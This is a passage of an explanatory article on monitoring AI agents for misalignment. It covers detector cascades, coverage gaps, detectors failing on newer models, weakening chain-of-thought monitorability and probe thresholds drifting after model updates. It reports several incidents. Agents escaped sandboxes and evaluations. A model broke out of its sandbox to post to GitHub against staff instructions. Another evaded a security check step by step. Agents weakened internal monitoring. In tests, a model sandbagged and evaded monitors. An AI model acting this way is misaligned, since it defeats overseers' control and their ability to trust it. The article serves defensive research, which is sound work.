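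OpenAI runs two kinds of investigating agent. One looks for security incidents that need someone to intervene, such as an escape from an isolated environment. The other looks for misaligned behaviour worth studying that may not be urgent. When the fourth stage is skipped, only the first kind can alert responders directly, so a false alert about behaviour that is only worth studying doesn't have to interrupt anyone.

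### Traffic that bypasses the probes

The second stage also reads a random 5% of the traffic the probes did not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, and the sample can reveal failures the probes missed.

Reviewing the sample of unflagged sessions can take more work than reviewing the flagged ones. In the running example at a base rate of 0.1%, the first detector leaves 98,911 sessions unflagged. A 5% sample of those is about 4,950 sessions, more than four times the number flagged. If the second stage wrongly flagged 2% of the sample too, it would add about 99 false alerts, and overall precision would fall from 80% to about 41%. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the sample, it would add about five. The lower rate is more plausible if ordinary sessions are much easier to judge than the ones the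 first detector flagged.

Internal coding traffic from Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the language model. So does traffic from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's most advanced models, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean that they flag too much of this traffic to be useful. A first stage that sends nearly everything to the next stage saves little computation and can still discard some real failures.

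Skipping the probes removes one source of misses. If the second stage in the running example read every session and still recognised 90% of failures, overall recall would be 90% instead of 81%. But it would then read 100,000 sessions instead of 1,089, and could raise many more false alerts for the investigating agent to check.

For this traffic, the language model runs whenever the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to make room for more. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Training continues during an investigation, so a slow stage doesn't delay it, but the agent can also keep acting before anyone responds. During a training run in September 2026, a model reached the internet from an isolated environment. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

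Diario TI reports that false alerts still prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every kind of work. Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page someone at night. Alerts from most other work reach staff only during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would reduce the delay in responding, but some false alerts would then interrupt legitimate work.

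OpenAI did not publish detection rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the cascade's recall or precision. It did report that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna. Part of that advantage came from instructions that OpenAI had optimised for Sol.

### Coverage

A detector's recall applies only to the traffic that it scores. Coverage is the share of traffic that reaches the detector. If failures are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, the share of all failures that the detector catches is

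coverage × recall

Before the October expansion, researchers working with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's system could monitor 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as strong, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. At that coverage, a two-stage review with the running example's 81% recall would catch 61% to 76% of all failures.

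In March, OpenAI had estimated its coverage of internal coding traffic at 99.9%. The two estimates are for different traffic at different times, so they don't show that coverage fell. A coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the developer states which models and uses it includes.

Failures may also be more common where nobody is monitoring. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began when OpenAI agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations, so the monitors could not have detected the escape, however high their recall. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its expanded monitoring system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the escape.

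Even a small gap in coverage matters when failures are rare. With 99.9% coverage, 100 of 100,000 sessions go unmonitored. At a base rate of 0.1%, those 100 sessions would probably contain no failures. But if they came from unusual set-ups in which one session in ten failed, they would contain ten. The running example's first detector misses the same number across all 100,000 sessions at the 0.1% base rate. In March, most of OpenAI's unmonitored coding traffic came from custom or local set-ups.

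By the end of October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored all internal Codex traffic and most work by other models that it considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of most internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

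Coverage outside the company is narrower. OpenAI's external system monitors tool use by models that have crossed its critical threshold for cybersecurity, but only through some of its APIs. Agreements not to retain customers' data can also limit the context available to the monitor. Where the product supports it, the system can pause the conversation and prompt the user to review what happened, and business customers can send alerts to their own security teams. Flagged cases don't routinely go to OpenAI's reviewers, so the final check often depends on people who may have less experience judging such alerts.

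OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company's monitoring results depend on the work its models are given and on the failures its monitors can detect. OpenAI's researchers may also use agents differently from other people, so a rate measured inside the company may not hold for customers.

Coverage can change without the developer deciding to change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. A developer can check coverage, without labelling any failures, by comparing the sessions the detector scored with an independent record of the sessions that ran. The agents must not be able to alter that record.

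## Why do detectors built on older models miss new failures?

A detector can check all of a company's traffic and still miss a newer model's failures, because its developers built it from examples of what earlier models did. For the same reason, it can flag the newer model's normal conduct, and both mistakes are called targeting errors.

A targeting error is hard to detect from the number of alerts. Suppose a new model fails in 100 of 100,000 sessions, as often as its predecessor, but half of its failures are of a new kind that the running example's detector flags no more often than harmless sessions. The detector then catches about 46 failures instead of 90, but total alerts fall only from 1,089 to about 1,045, because 999 of them are false in both cases.

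### Four sources of targeting error

A change of model can cause targeting errors in four ways, shown here with invented examples:

- The old failure disappears and a different one appears. An older agent claimed to have finished tasks that a restriction had blocked. The new agent makes no such claims, but it looks for a way around the restriction.
- The same failure looks different. The older agent announced its false successes in one cheerful line. The new one writes a detailed technical report on tests it never ran.
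- Harmless behaviour comes to resemble the old failure. The older agent ran for hours only when something had gone wrong, so the detector learned to flag long runs. The new agent often works for hours on legitimate tasks.
- The signal that the detector reads becomes weaker. The older agent wrote its plans in its chain of thought. The new one can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Retraining the detector on the new model's sessions can help if the model's behaviour has changed, but it can't recover a signal that those sessions no longer contain.

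### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new failures in a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

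In one case, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark it was working on asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and after about an hour it found a weakness in the sandbox that let it post to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

OpenAI's existing tests did not capture these failures. Recordings of the earlier models would have been little help in building a detector, because those models gave up before such failures could occur.

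Many safety controls also judge one action at a time, which works better for short tasks than long ones. In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable, although nobody would have approved the outcome. Its reasoning explicitly described avoiding the check, so a monitor that read the whole run had clear evidence.

OpenAI added such a monitor before restoring access to the model. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low-severity. This is limited evidence about future failures, because OpenAI had developed the safeguards in response to incidents with that model. The model also didn't always repeat its original behaviour in the replays. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately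 conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

### Detection across 23 model versions

The clearest measurement of how detectors perform across model generations comes from detecting AI-written text rather than AI misbehaviour. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) studied detectors that journals could use to find text written by language models. They took 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018, before ChatGPT existed, and had 23 model versions rewrite each one by reducing it to a list of key points and then expanding the list into a new abstract. Fourteen of the versions came from OpenAI, five from Alibaba and four from Meta, and they were released between June 2023 and August 2026.

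Nakajima and Mizuno trained small language models as detectors to distinguish the rewrites from the originals. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written abstracts. Recall is the share of rewrites that the detector caught. The table shows the results under four policies for maintaining a detector.

| Policy | Training data | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | The version being tested | Median 99.9% |
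| Past and current versions | That version and the company's earlier ones | Median 99.3% |
| Past versions only | The company's earlier versions | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, 26.6% for GPT-5, 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | The company's earliest version in the study | From GPT-4, at most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later; from Qwen2.5, 86% for Qwen3.8 |

A developer that has just released a model usually has examples only from earlier versions, as in the third row. Under that policy, recall stayed high through most releases, including Alibaba's move to Qwen3 and Meta's to Llama 4, but collapsed at two others. Because recall fell suddenly rather than gradually, a detector's age is a poor guide to whether it still works.

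Nakajima and Mizuno also trained one detector on each version and tested it on all the others. The detector trained on GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a model from another company, but the one trained on GPT-4 caught only 0.2% of those by GPT-5.4. The GPT-4 detector flags 1% of human-written abstracts, more than it flagged of GPT-5.4's rewrites, so its likelihood ratio was about 0.2 and a flag was evidence against GPT-5.4 having written the text.

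Detectors trained on newer models also missed rewrites by older ones. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's in 41. A company that replaces its detector with each release could therefore lose the ability to monitor older models that customers still use.

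Differences in vocabulary largely tracked these failures. For two versions with word frequencies P and Q, and with M as the average of the two, Nakajima and Mizuno calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. JSD is 0 when the word frequencies are identical and 1 when the two versions share no words. Across 253 pairs of versions, recall tended to fall as JSD rose (rank correlation −0.85). Recall collapsed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from that of their nearest predecessors. The correlation doesn't show that vocabulary causes the failures, but a developer could still calculate JSD from a sample of a new model's text and use it to decide which detectors to retest first.

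Pangram, a commercial detector that the NeurIPS conference used to screen submissions to one of its tracks in 2026, had a similar problem. It flagged only one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its miss rate was not significantly related to a model version's release date.

These figures can't be applied directly to safety detectors. An authorship detector relies on wording, but a safety detector can judge actions, such as deleting a file without permission, that are failures however the model words its output. A detector that judges actions might therefore transfer better to new models. But the human-written abstracts stayed the same throughout the study, so there was no reason for the false-positive rate to rise. A safety detector has to distinguish a new model's failures from its harmless behavior, and both can change with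 a new release.

### An apparently opposite trend

Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained detectors to mark which passages of a text a language model had written, and the detectors did better on text from newer models. One detector's F1 score rose by 0.11 for each year later that the writing model was released.

They attribute this trend to model size. The oldest models in their test set were also the smallest open-source ones, and F1 was 0.29 to 0.50 on several of these, compared with 0.83 to 0.90 on leading commercial models. The detectors had also trained on text from the same collection of models, so the trend doesn't show how the detectors would perform on text from a later model.

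In another experiment, Tolstykh and colleagues removed a whole model family, such as every Llama model, from the training data and tested a detector on one member of that family. Across the three families they tried, recall at a 1% false-positive rate never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. This agrees with the GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 result, since the training data still contained many models from the same period. In both studies, detectors transferred well between companies. Only Nakajima and Mizuno tested transfer to later generations, and recall collapsed in that test.

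The passage detectors' recall also dropped as texts got longer, from 84% in texts of up to 200 words to 15% in texts of 2,000 words or more, while precision stayed at about 95%. A newer model could therefore reduce a detector's recall just by writing longer replies, without producing more false alerts.

### Training on known misbehaviour

*AutoMonitor-Bench* contains 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour and half harmless responses to the same tasks. The misbehaviour falls into three categories: breaches of safety rules or permissions; sycophancy and bias; and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it. Among the 22 language models tested as monitors, those that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

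The researchers then tested whether training on familiar misbehaviour helps a monitor recognise other kinds. They assembled 153,581 training examples and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Training on insecure code and similar breaches cut the model's miss rate on that category from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the fine-tuned model missed 86% of specification gaming in code.

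Fine-tuning on the full set also increased the share of specification gaming that the monitor missed, from 49% to 70%. It had apparently narrowed the range of misbehaviour the monitor flagged. A developer who tested the monitor only on the kinds of misbehaviour in its training data would have seen an improvement.

When trained on sycophancy in question answering, by contrast, the monitor missed few failures in almost every category but flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. At a false-positive rate of 64%, even perfect recall gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so its flags were nearly useless for finding a rare failure.

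The researchers produced many of these samples by adding cues or loopholes to prompts, so the miss rates may differ for misbehaviour that arises in ordinary use. The experiment also compares kinds of misbehaviour rather than generations of models, so it is most relevant when a new model's failures differ in kind from those of older models.

### Flagging the unfamiliar

Since nobody can collect examples of a failure before it appears, a detector could look for anything unlike its training data, or "out of distribution". Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using a benchmark called MOOD. Developers have trained existing safety classifiers on most known failures, and would probably train any new failures out of the next generation of models. The researchers therefore trained their own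 detectors on a restricted dataset and held back seven kinds of failure for testing.

Their basic detector was a guard model, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They combined it with detectors of unfamiliar conversations. One measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicted the words in a new conversation. Another measured Mahalanobis distance, or how far a conversation's activations were from those of the safe training conversations, adjusted for the normal variation among the safe ones.

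To compare detectors, Feng and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate. For a detector with score S, they chose the threshold t that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded. Recall on a set of failures was then

P(S(x) > t), for a conversation x drawn from that set

The combined score was the guard model's score plus λ times the unfamiliarity score. The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar failures, so the held-back failures did not affect the choice.

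The table shows recall for detectors based on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. The last column shows results for a prompted model that judged conversations against written principles.

| Failure | Guard model | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 50.1% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 13.8% |
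| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 20.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 33.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 10.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

In the paper's main result, average recall rose from 38.8% for the guard model to 45.7% with both additions. These averages include the familiar failures. On the seven held-back kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain was large compared with that from a bigger model. In another model family, the best 1.5-billion-parameter combination matched or beat a guard model about 20 times its size.

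No method reached 20% on hidden tool use, false claims about tools or insecure code. In the guard model's training data, tool calls always succeeded and were labeled "safe". The model learned to treat them as safe, so it missed cases where a call failed but the assistant claimed it had worked. Perplexity didn't help because only a few words in these conversations were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hid them.

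Unfamiliar conversations can also be harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them, but the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the distance detector's training data reduced this to 7.6% without changing average recall on failures.

This could greatly reduce precision. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions contain unfamiliar failures, and 5% of the harmless sessions are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones. At the average recall for the seven held-back kinds, the guard model would catch 31 failures and raise about 950 false alerts. With Mahalanobis distance added, it would catch 38 failures and raise about 5,860 false alerts. A correction like the one for Swahili would reduce the false alerts to about 1,330. A release that introduces many new harmless behaviours would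 require many such corrections, and reviewers would first have to confirm that each behaviour was harmless. The tool-sequence detector described earlier had a similar problem, flagging most harmless runs because their tool names were unfamiliar.

### A weaker chain of thought

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought depends on the model writing down the relevant reasoning. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. It says a model that states in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits this.

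In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. OpenAI considered this reassuring because a model without such control would have difficulty hiding its reasoning from a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra could control its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and could sometimes avoid detection during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid coded messages in its reasoning.

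OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it hides anything in ordinary use. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for more severe misbehaviour about half as many times as it flagged Sol. However, part of that difference may come from failures the monitor missed.

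The problem also affects monitors that read more than the chain of thought. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol's for most output lengths. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites the same card as evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less informative for the most advanced systems. It also notes that Astra can complete many more tasks without any chain of thought. On those tasks, Astra needn't write any reasoning for a monitor to read.

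Models can become harder to monitor through their chains of thought without any developer intending it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one. Models that predicted text better before further training were also better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

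### Training on several generations

In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, training a detector on several generations of models instead of one worked well once the training data included the newest version, but did little to prepare the detector for a new generation. A detector trained on all 11 versions released before GPT-5, from all three companies, caught 26.7% of GPT-5's rewrites, while one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions caught 26.6%.

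Covering many versions at once also had a drawback. Nakajima and Mizuno compared a single detector trained on all 23 versions with 23 separate detectors, counting an abstract as flagged if any one of the 23 flagged it. They also raised the separate detectors' thresholds until the group flagged about as few human-written abstracts as the single detector did.

| Screen | Human-written abstracts flagged | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
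|---|---|---|
| One detector trained on all versions | 0.8% | 33.8% |
| 23 detectors, original thresholds | 11.9% | 1.4% |
| 23 detectors, raised thresholds | About 1% | About 17% |

If the 23 detectors had made independent mistakes, at least one would have flagged 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21%, of human-written abstracts. Their mistakes partly overlapped, so together they flagged 11.9%. For a rare failure, that rate would still produce almost 12,000 false alerts in 100,000 sessions, compared with about 800 for the single detector.

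The single detector was trained on only one rewrite of each training paper, so fewer than 140 of its roughly 3,200 rewrites came from Muse-Glimmer. Even when trained on every available rewrite, it still missed 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The single detector worked well for most other versions, with a median miss rate of 2.8%.

Feng and colleagues tested whether training a guard model on more varied misbehaviour helps it catch other kinds of failure. For each held-back kind of failure, they trained one guard model on the other six kinds together. They compared it with six guard models that had each trained on one of those kinds, counting a catch if any of the six flagged the conversation. The model trained on all six kinds did much better on hidden tool use and scheming, but about the same on most of the others. Varied training data is therefore worth having, but a developer can't rely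 on it to cover the next model's failures.

### Judging conduct against a written standard

A developer could instead prompt a general model to judge conduct against a written standard. A rule such as "stay within what the user has authorised" covers failures nobody has seen yet, including the long-running model's public post. The AlignmentCheck monitor described earlier works similarly, and was the only detector in that study that transferred between benchmarks. The second stage of OpenAI's internal monitoring is also a general model that reviews agents' conduct.

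In the MOOD tests, the prompted judge did worse than the guard model on four of the seven held-back kinds of failure. It occasionally gave safe conversations very poor scores, so keeping its false-positive rate at 1% required a threshold so strict that it missed most failures. It still did better than every other method on hidden tool use, where the guard model's training had misled it. The judge was a fairly small model that Feng and colleagues had trained only to follow general instructions, so this was a weak test of what a leading model could do.

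Even with a written standard for what counts as a failure, a monitor has to be able to recognise one, and models differ widely in this ability. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 prompted monitors, whose miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Many missed sycophancy and bias in particular, and asking them to quote evidence helped little, probably because no single passage showed the problem.

A general judge is probably most useful just after a release, when nobody has examples of the new model's failures. As reviewers confirm real cases, the developer can use them to train a detector that is more precise and costs less to run. Replacing the judge before that detector has performed well on the new model's sessions would risk missing new failures again.

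Neither approach restores information that is missing from the chain of thought. OpenAI concludes from Astra's results that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on reading the model's reasoning. A monitor can use actions or activations instead, but updating a model changes its activations too.

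## What does a model update do to a detector's threshold?

A model update can multiply a detector's false alerts if it changes the detector's scores and the developer keeps the old threshold. This can happen even if the targeted failure stays the same and the detector still ranks failures above harmless sessions. Activation probes are especially prone to this because an updated model computes different activations for the same text.

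Most probes are linear, so the score is a weighted sum of the activations at one layer:

score = w · x + b

A probe scores a text from the model's activations, using a list of weights and a constant. Developers fit the weights and constant to labelled examples run through one particular model, then choose a threshold. If they later update the model but not the probe, the same text can get a different score and land on the other side of the threshold. A text classifier gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, so its scores change only if the new model writes or behaves differently.

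Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models with the same number of layers and activations per layer. The probes did no better than chance, because the activation at a given position means something different in each model. Updating a single model usually changes its activations much less than switching to another model does. After an update, the probe may still separate failures from harmless sessions, even if all its scores move up or down.

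### Scores that shift together

Suppose a probe scores ten harmless sessions and four failures, and its threshold is 8. The table shows invented scores before an update, after an update that adds 3 to every score, and after one that subtracts 3.

| | Harmless sessions | Failures | False alerts | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10, 11 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.975 |
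| 3 added | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 11 | 10, 12, 13, 14 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.975 |
| 3 subtracted | −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 4 | 0.975 |

The failure scores higher in 39 of the 40 possible pairs of a failure and a harmless session, so AUROC is 0.975. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change which member of a pair scores higher, so AUROC is the same in every row. But the threshold is still 8, so the first update triples the false alerts and the second makes the probe miss three of the four failures.

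The same shift in scores multiplies a low false-positive rate by a larger factor than a high one. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, raising them all by one standard deviation increases a 5% false-positive rate to 26% (about 5 times), a 1% rate to 9% (about 9 times) and a 0.1% rate to 1.8% (about 18 times). A detector for a rare failure needs a very low false-positive rate, so the rate at its threshold is particularly sensitive to an update.

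### Which updates make probes stale

A frozen probe is one that the developer leaves unchanged after updating the model, and it is stale if it no longer separates the two classes well. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen linear probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, requests that a model should refuse, and high-stakes situations.

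Duan applied twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. Three of these kept the added weights separate, three merged them into the model, and one, QLoRA, added them to a quantised model. With six layers and five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 usable combinations, or cells.

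Duan set the criteria for staleness before the full run. A drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as big, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 after the update counted as no longer usable. Only probes that started at 0.75 or higher were included.

| Update | Cells | Big drop | No longer usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
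| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve what a model computes, while fine-tuning deliberately changes it, which probably explains most of the difference between their effects. The frequency of big drops also varied by target. They occurred in 57% of cells for personal information but only 8% for requests that the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates had retrained how the models handle personal information, which may be one reason the personal-information probes did worst.

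The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. In each of 42 cells, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and these probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan therefore tried to repair the frozen probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map A that approximates the old activations from the new ones. The frozen probe then takes Ax as input instead of the new activation x.

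In a set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered half the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70, so a repaired probe could still be worse than the original.

Model updates again reduced recall at low false-positive rates more than they reduced AUROC. For probes that detect harmful requests, median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Duan did not report the false-positive rate that the original threshold produced after each update.

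### Frozen thresholds across 16 updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured that rate. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and froze the probe and the threshold. They tested 16 updates between public models of up to nine billion parameters and tested two of those updates on a second dataset, which gave 18 combinations of update and dataset. They measured all rates per prompt.

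In one study, a threshold fails closed if a model update at least doubles its false-positive rate, and fails open if the update cuts that rate by half or more. The first phase mainly covered updates that turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The threshold failed closed in eight of nine cells. The second phase mainly covered later releases and training steps of models that already followed instructions. In that phase, the threshold failed closed in two of nine cells and open in one.

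The table gives six of the 18 cells. The second column is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it.

| Update | Change in false-positive rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | × 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | × 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
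| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | × 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | × 0.9 | 82.8% to 81.4% | 0.987 to 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table lists this ratio as 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages ratios over many random splits of the data.) AUROC changed by 0.0058 in that cell and by no more in any other. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

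Recall rose in all ten cells where the threshold failed closed, so the harm was extra false alerts. In the one cell where it failed open, recall fell by half. AUROC barely changed in either case, so it could not distinguish the two failures.

The two phases also differ in how the models read the prompts, so the study can't show that the kind of update caused the difference in failures. With a probe that read only the last position of the prompt, no threshold in the second phase failed closed, and two more failed open. Thresholds set to a looser target, flagging 5% of harmless prompts, were somewhat more stable, with five of the 18 cells failing closed instead of ten.

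These counts are descriptive because Shire and Kim had not predicted them. The researchers did register 107 other predictions in their own code repository, in most cases before running the analysis. Of these, 69 held and 24 failed outright, mostly because the effects were smaller than predicted.

### What the shift costs when failures are rare

The table applies the worst increase to the running example, with 100,000 sessions, a base rate of 0.1% and recall held at 90%.

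| | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 90 | 1,009 | 8% | 12 |
| After the update | 90 | 15,105 | 0.6% | 169 |

If a catch is worth 100 reviews, the detector was clearly worth running before the update but no longer is. Its break-even base rate rose from about 0.011% to 0.17%. Holding recall fixed simplifies the comparison but slightly understates the detector's performance after the update, because recall rose in the real case. With the recall that Shire and Kim measured, precision would fall from 3.8% to 0.5%.

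A developer would probably notice 14,000 extra alerts, but the opposite shift is easier to miss. At the same base rate, the Mistral probe that failed open would go from about 74 correct alerts and 999 false ones to about 37 correct and 55 false. Precision would rise from 7% to 40%, and reviewers would have less than a tenth as many alerts to read, but missed failures would rise from 26 to about 63. Someone who looked only at the alerts might conclude that the new model fails less often and that the detector has improved.

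### Estimating the new false-positive rate

Shire and Kim tested whether two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores, could account for these changes. Write μ₀ and σ₀ for the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ for those after it. Their model moves and stretches each old score to match:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

The model then counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold. In 63 cells from the second phase, which included several layers per update, it predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, confirming a registered prediction. Much of that success came from cells where the rate had changed little. Among the 22 cells where the rate had moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that accurate in 17. It also needs scores from the updated model, so it can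 explain a change only after the update.

The spread of harmless scores matters because the threshold is far out in the tail. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, the false-positive rate becomes 3.4%. If it also raises the standard deviation to 1.2, the rate becomes 6.4%. In the registered test, a version of the model that used only the mean was accurate in 73.0% of cells.

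The same idea gives developers a check that needs no new labels. They keep the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold, score them with the updated model and calculate

estimated change = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where Q(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies above z. The check raises a warning if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared the check with a rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria, using 156 cells from every second layer of the first-phase models. They counted a cell as damaged if the update had doubled or halved its false-positive rate, which was true of about 103 cells. The check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cells, while the AUROC rule flagged two, or 1.9%. The check also cleared 89.8% of the undamaged cells. These results are descriptive. Counting how many stored prompts reached the threshold before and after the update worked about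 as well, flagging 93.6% of the damaged cells and clearing 88.6% of the undamaged ones.

The check also has a base-rate problem. If only 5% of updates were damaging, about two-thirds of its warnings would be false. False warnings matter less here than for a monitor, because the developer can respond to one by rescoring some prompts.

### Recalibration

Recalibration means setting the threshold again for the updated model without retraining the probe. The developer scores the stored harmless prompts with the new model and picks the threshold that 1% of them reach. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, though this result is also descriptive. Recalibration took one pass over 1,000 prompts.

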